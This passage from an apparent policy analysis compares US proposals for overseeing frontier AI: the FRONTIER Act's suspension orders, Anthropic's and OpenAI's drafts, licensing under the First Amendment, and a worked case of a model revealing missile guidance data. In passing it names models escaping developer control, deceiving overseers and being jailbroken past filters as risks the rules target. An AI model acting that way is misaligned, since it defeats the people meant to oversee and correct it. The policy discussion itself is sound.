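A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving non-public help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. To stop a model, the Secretary would have to find in writing that such a risk is present or impending.

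In an emergency the Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand. It could then request a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A final order would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Every order would have to state its basis and what would end it.

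Anthropic had almost none of these protections in June 2026. But they might not have shortened its 18-day suspension, because courts couldn't review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional claims. Anthropic's main defense, that weaker models could do the same thing, might also have been harder to use. The bill excludes information available elsewhere, unless the only other source is another AI model.

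The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That protection is valuable, but Commerce could try to get around it by arguing that the risk of foreign military intelligence services obtaining the models is a different ground. Commerce based the June order partly on that risk.

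The bill offers little to a developer that wants to report controlled information. Officials would have to limit access to incident reports, and assessment reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. But nothing prevents officials from using a report against the company that filed it. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive incident reports, and the bill lets them sue developers.

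Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. That criticism seems right, because although the Secretary could stop a model at the last moment, before that officials could mostly demand more assessments, and the verifier could only recommend repairs.

The bill's future is unclear. In September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and perhaps a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The bill as introduced would override state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. On November 19 Trahan released an outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026).

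*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Bills that haven't passed by then expire, so a new version would have to start again.

The 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months. It would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is more than six times CAISI's current budget, and the FRONTIER Act contains no comparable funding. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the draft's main frontier requirements as transparency, incident reporting,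 whistleblower protection and independent verification, none of which is a power to stop a release.

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could halt a model, and no other agency could suspend one. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As reported, the list leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no AI incident disclosed so far has caused damage on the required scale, though the test concerns future risk.

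After June, Anthropic has an obvious interest in having a judge check Commerce's power over it. Its draft also looks milder than the framework it published that month, which Khan describes as an aviation-style testing regime under which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail the tests.

OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but a developer could release its model whatever the result, or if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity. OpenAI accepts liability for severe harms and does not propose a blanket safe harbor. That could give the evaluation some force, since a company that ignored a bad result would look careless in court. But the blueprint doesn't define a severe risk or explain how the liability would work.

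Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed a scheme closer to licensing. Their bill would require the most powerful developers to submit their models to the Energy Department for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. This would amount to licensing if models that failed the test had to stay off the market.

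### Constitutional limits

Requiring a license to release a model could amount to requiring a license to speak, which would be a prior restraint. Prior restraints, such as the *Progressive* injunction, stop speech before it happens instead of penalizing it afterward, and courts are especially suspicious of them.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text that people create with it, but not its weights. They still expect courts to accept a licensing system as long as it has procedural safeguards. (Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favors strict limits on AI development, but the paper takes the legal obstacles seriously.)

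The closest precedent for a challenge to mandatory licensing comes from export control. State Department rules required Daniel Bernstein to get a license before publishing Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal district court agreed with him that the requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. An appeals panel upheld the decision in 1999 for source code, without extending it to object code. The appeals court then withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, which never reached the Supreme Court.

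Weights are more like object code than source code, so *Bernstein* does little to protect them. A model's explanation of a missile component, however, is ordinary text, which is harder to dismiss as purely functional. In *United States v. Edler Industries* (1978), a case about missile technology, an appeals court upheld export controls on technical data, but only by reading them to cover data significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. A license that depended on whether a model could discuss military technology in general would be much broader than the controls the court upheld.

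In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film licensing law partly because the censor could keep a film off the screen without going to court, and the exhibitor had no assurance of a prompt ruling. Whether those rules apply to models is unsettled. If they do, Anthropic's draft would easily satisfy them, because a judge has to act first. The FRONTIER Act would be more vulnerable, because its provisional orders can last 45 days without ordinary court review.

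An agency would take a legal risk by creating a licensing system on its own, because under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Mark and Scher worry that even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. They also advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to build or release a model, because that determines what process the government owes the developer before taking that right away.

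A voluntary safe harbor mostly avoids these problems because the developer agrees to the conditions. It wouldn't settle whether the underlying export rules can constitutionally apply to a model's answers, and participating companies would have less reason to bring a case that would settle it.

### Three schemes compared

A third option, between a voluntary safe harbor and a license, would require every covered developer to report controlled outputs. Developers that reported honestly and fixed the problem would get the same protection as under a voluntary scheme.

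| | Voluntary safe harbor | Mandatory reporting with a safe harbor | Licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling firms | Stay out | Must report what they find, but may avoid looking | Can't lawfully release a covered model |
| Information gained | Detailed, from those that join | Broad, and candid if officials keep their promises | Broadest, but written to win approval |
| Speed | No wait for approval | Little delay | Weeks or months |
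| Cost to developers | Lowest, and optional | Moderate | Highest, including lost sales |
| Agency capacity | A small office and borrowed experts | More staff, to check who isn't reporting | Enough staff to judge every covered model |
| Secrecy | A few sensitive reports | Many sensitive reports | A sensitive file on every covered model |
| Capture | Firms can threaten to leave | Firms help define what to report | Firms help write the test, which can keep rivals out |
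| Small firms | Can stay out, but may not afford to join | Need a size threshold or help with costs | Hardest hit if the threshold covers them |
| Open weights | No way to prevent a dangerous release | A warning, if the developer finds the problem in time | Can prevent a release that nobody could undo |
| Urgent risk | Depends on other legal powers | Earlier warning, but the same powers | The agency can withhold or suspend approval |

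Licensing has its clearest advantage with open-weight models, because the government has to act before they are released. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acts in concert with it, but they couldn't retrieve a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require certain developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*), but a developer that has published its weights can't shut down other people's copies.

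The cost of licensing probably matters most to firms just below the frontier. Khan calls audits and evaluations a "tollbooth" at the point where a startup becomes a frontier developer. A large company can pay for them and may benefit if the requirements discourage competitors. The FRONTIER Act's spending thresholds reduce this problem, but a license based on computing power alone would not.

All three schemes risk capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop its methods with the developers it evaluates. In a voluntary scheme, a company that helped write a lenient test would gain some undeserved legal protection. Under a licensing scheme, it would also gain official approval it could show customers, and it might have influenced which competitors failed.

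### Missile data found before release

Suppose a US citizen in San Francisco is testing a model three weeks before launch. The model gives the tester a non-public method for improving a missile's guidance system. DDTC would probably consider that method ITAR technical data. No foreign person has seen the answer, so nobody has violated the export rules yet.

Under the voluntary safe harbor, a participating developer sends a short notice without technical details and asks for instructions on the full report. Meanwhile, it blocks questions about missile guidance and tests the block in several languages. If the block works, the developer can launch on schedule and narrow the block once DDTC has identified which information is controlled. If a new jailbreak later gets past the block, the developer's penalty is waived or reduced.

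A developer outside the scheme can fix the problem without reporting it. That would be fine for public safety, but the government wouldn't learn about a weakness that other models may share. The developer can also launch the model without a fix, but its own test records would then count against it.

Under **mandatory reporting with a safe harbor**, both developers must send the notice, and both get protection if they repair the model. The second could still launch without a fix, but officials would know what it had found and could warn other companies or use export law to restrict the model.

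This works only if the reporting rule covers the discovery, and the FRONTIER Act's rule probably wouldn't cover it. The bill requires incident reports for stolen weights, harm that has already occurred, loss of control, and certain kinds of deception by a model. These categories don't include an alarming answer in a test. Missiles aren't on the bill's list of weapons, so an answer about them would matter only if it helped someone develop or release a listed weapon, such as a nuclear warhead. The developer could therefore honestly conclude that it had nothing to report.

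Under a mandatory scheme, a developer couldn't refuse to report on the ground that the report would incriminate it, because companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege. A developer's employees do, so the scheme would still need to protect the individuals whose names and decisions appear in the report.

Under licensing, the developer must include the finding in its application. The agency consults DDTC, requires a fix and tests the model again. If classification takes three weeks and the new test takes two, the launch is two weeks late, even if the developer had a good filter on the first day. In return, a developer that refuses to fix the model can't lawfully launch it.

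That benefit depends on what the license covers. If approval required only that the model pose no catastrophic risk, officials could approve a model that reveals a missile guidance method because they judged that one method doesn't pose such a risk. The developer would then have a license to release the model but no permission to export missile data, and DDTC could still penalize the developer the first time the model gave that data to a foreign user. A licensing law would therefore need its own safe harbor, or at least a rule that DDTC and BIS must respect the approval.

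A dishonest developer could also omit the finding. The agency's testers might discover it, but they would be testing for many dangers and might never ask about missile guidance. Licensing is much better at preventing open refusals to cooperate than at preventing concealment.

### Whether the wrong firms volunteer

The main objection to a voluntary scheme is that it attracts the companies that need it least. Careful developers already test their models and would happily accept legal protection for doing so, while careless ones would have to start testing and might discover expensive problems.

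Suppose ten developers each release a model. Eight are careful, each with a 5 percent chance of a serious leak, and two are careless, each with a 50 percent chance. On average there would be 1.4 leaks, 1.0 of them from the two careless firms. A voluntary scheme that halved the risk of its members, but that only the careful firms joined, would lower the average to 1.2, while a mandatory scheme that halved every firm's risk would lower it to 0.7.

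The second half of that comparison is too favorable to mandatory rules, because careless firms are also likely to comply badly. If the mandatory scheme halved the risk at the careful firms but reduced it by only a tenth at the careless ones, there would be 1.1 leaks on average, barely better than the voluntary result. A mandatory scheme is worth its higher cost only if officials can check the firms that would rather not cooperate.

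Volunteers may also be responsible for more of the danger than this example suggests. If the companies with the most capable models and the most users join, a small improvement in their safeguards could matter more than a large improvement at a minor competitor. But this could change quickly if a less careful developer caught up, particularly if it published its model's weights.

Defenders of voluntary schemes can also reply that a developer outside the safe harbor still faces strict liability under the export rules and may get no credit for cooperation. This is a good answer in principle, but how much that liability deters developers depends on the chance of getting caught. The reporting condition suggests that this chance is very low for a single answer to a foreign user.

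### Whether agencies know enough to decide

Opponents of licensing argue that officials don't understand frontier models well enough to judge them. Khan notes that evaluating a frontier model requires access to the model, current methods and people with experience at the leading developers, and that the government now has none of these. There is no accepted way to measure loss of control or the speed at which AI improves itself. An agency that had to settle such questions before approving a model would either guess or rely on the developer's analysis.

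Khan thinks the government could acquire these things. She suggests that, with roughly five frontier developers, a government-run assessment might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. That seems plausible for a small number of models, but the agency would compete for staff with the companies it regulates, which pay far more.

The objection is weaker for controlled information than for most AI risks, because the government decides what is controlled and the developer lacks that knowledge. The government's difficulty is getting the knowledge to the people testing the model. Khan warns that officials still lack usable arrangements for sharing such information and clearing people to see it, and that doing so may be harder than gathering the intelligence.

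The case for requiring government approval is limited to a few subjects, such as nuclear weapon design, where officials know what a dangerous answer looks like. It doesn't justify giving the same agency a veto over every possible catastrophic risk. Even this narrow requirement would delay a launch if the experts with security clearances were busy, so Congress would need to fund enough of them before imposing it.

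### The EU's binding duties and voluntary code

The European Union sets compulsory duties and offers an optional way to meet them. Under its AI Act, the developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations generally has to test it, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission. The developer doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can later restrict or recall the model, or fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

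A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how to comply with the law. Developers that sign the code can use it to demonstrate compliance, while those that don't must show that their own methods are adequate. Meta, for example, refused to sign in 2025 but has the same legal duties as the companies that did. The arrangement therefore avoids much of the problem with a purely voluntary scheme, which binds only the companies that join.

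The code offers less protection than a full safe harbor. The Commission can still fine a company that signs, but it must consider the company's commitments under the code when setting the fine. This gives developers some reason to sign.

A US version could require testing and reporting by law and reduce penalties for developers that follow an official code. Congress couldn't simply copy the European text because, as Khan points out, the EU code, US state laws and existing voluntary commitments don't share definitions, thresholds or reporting formats. The EU code's safety chapter also covers mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, so it would do little about the missile answer.

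The European system can make a US developer's export problem worse. If the developer described the missile method in a report to officials in Brussels, the report could be an unlicensed export of ITAR technical data.

### California's SB 813

Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have let state-approved private organizations certify AI systems whose developers volunteered for review. In the early version, certification gave the developer legal protection in lawsuits over personal injury and property damage. Supporters hoped this would persuade companies to accept outside scrutiny. Critics worried that a private certifier's mistake would weaken an injured person's claim.

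No clear evidence shows that this protection became law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of state frontier safety laws, but not SB 813. The list is incomplete and dates from July, so SB 813 could still have been enacted later without the liability provision. A developer shouldn't rely on the early draft. Even if the protection had survived, it would have applied to private lawsuits under state law, not to federal export penalties.

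The FRONTIER Act uses a similar system of independent verifiers but protects the verifiers instead of the developers. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by its own willful misconduct. Injured people could still sue the model's developer, which would get no immunity. This avoids the situation that worried Brundage and colleagues, in which nobody is liable.

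The verifier's immunity covers claims for losses from a catastrophe, so it wouldn't protect a verifier that broke the export rules during an assessment.
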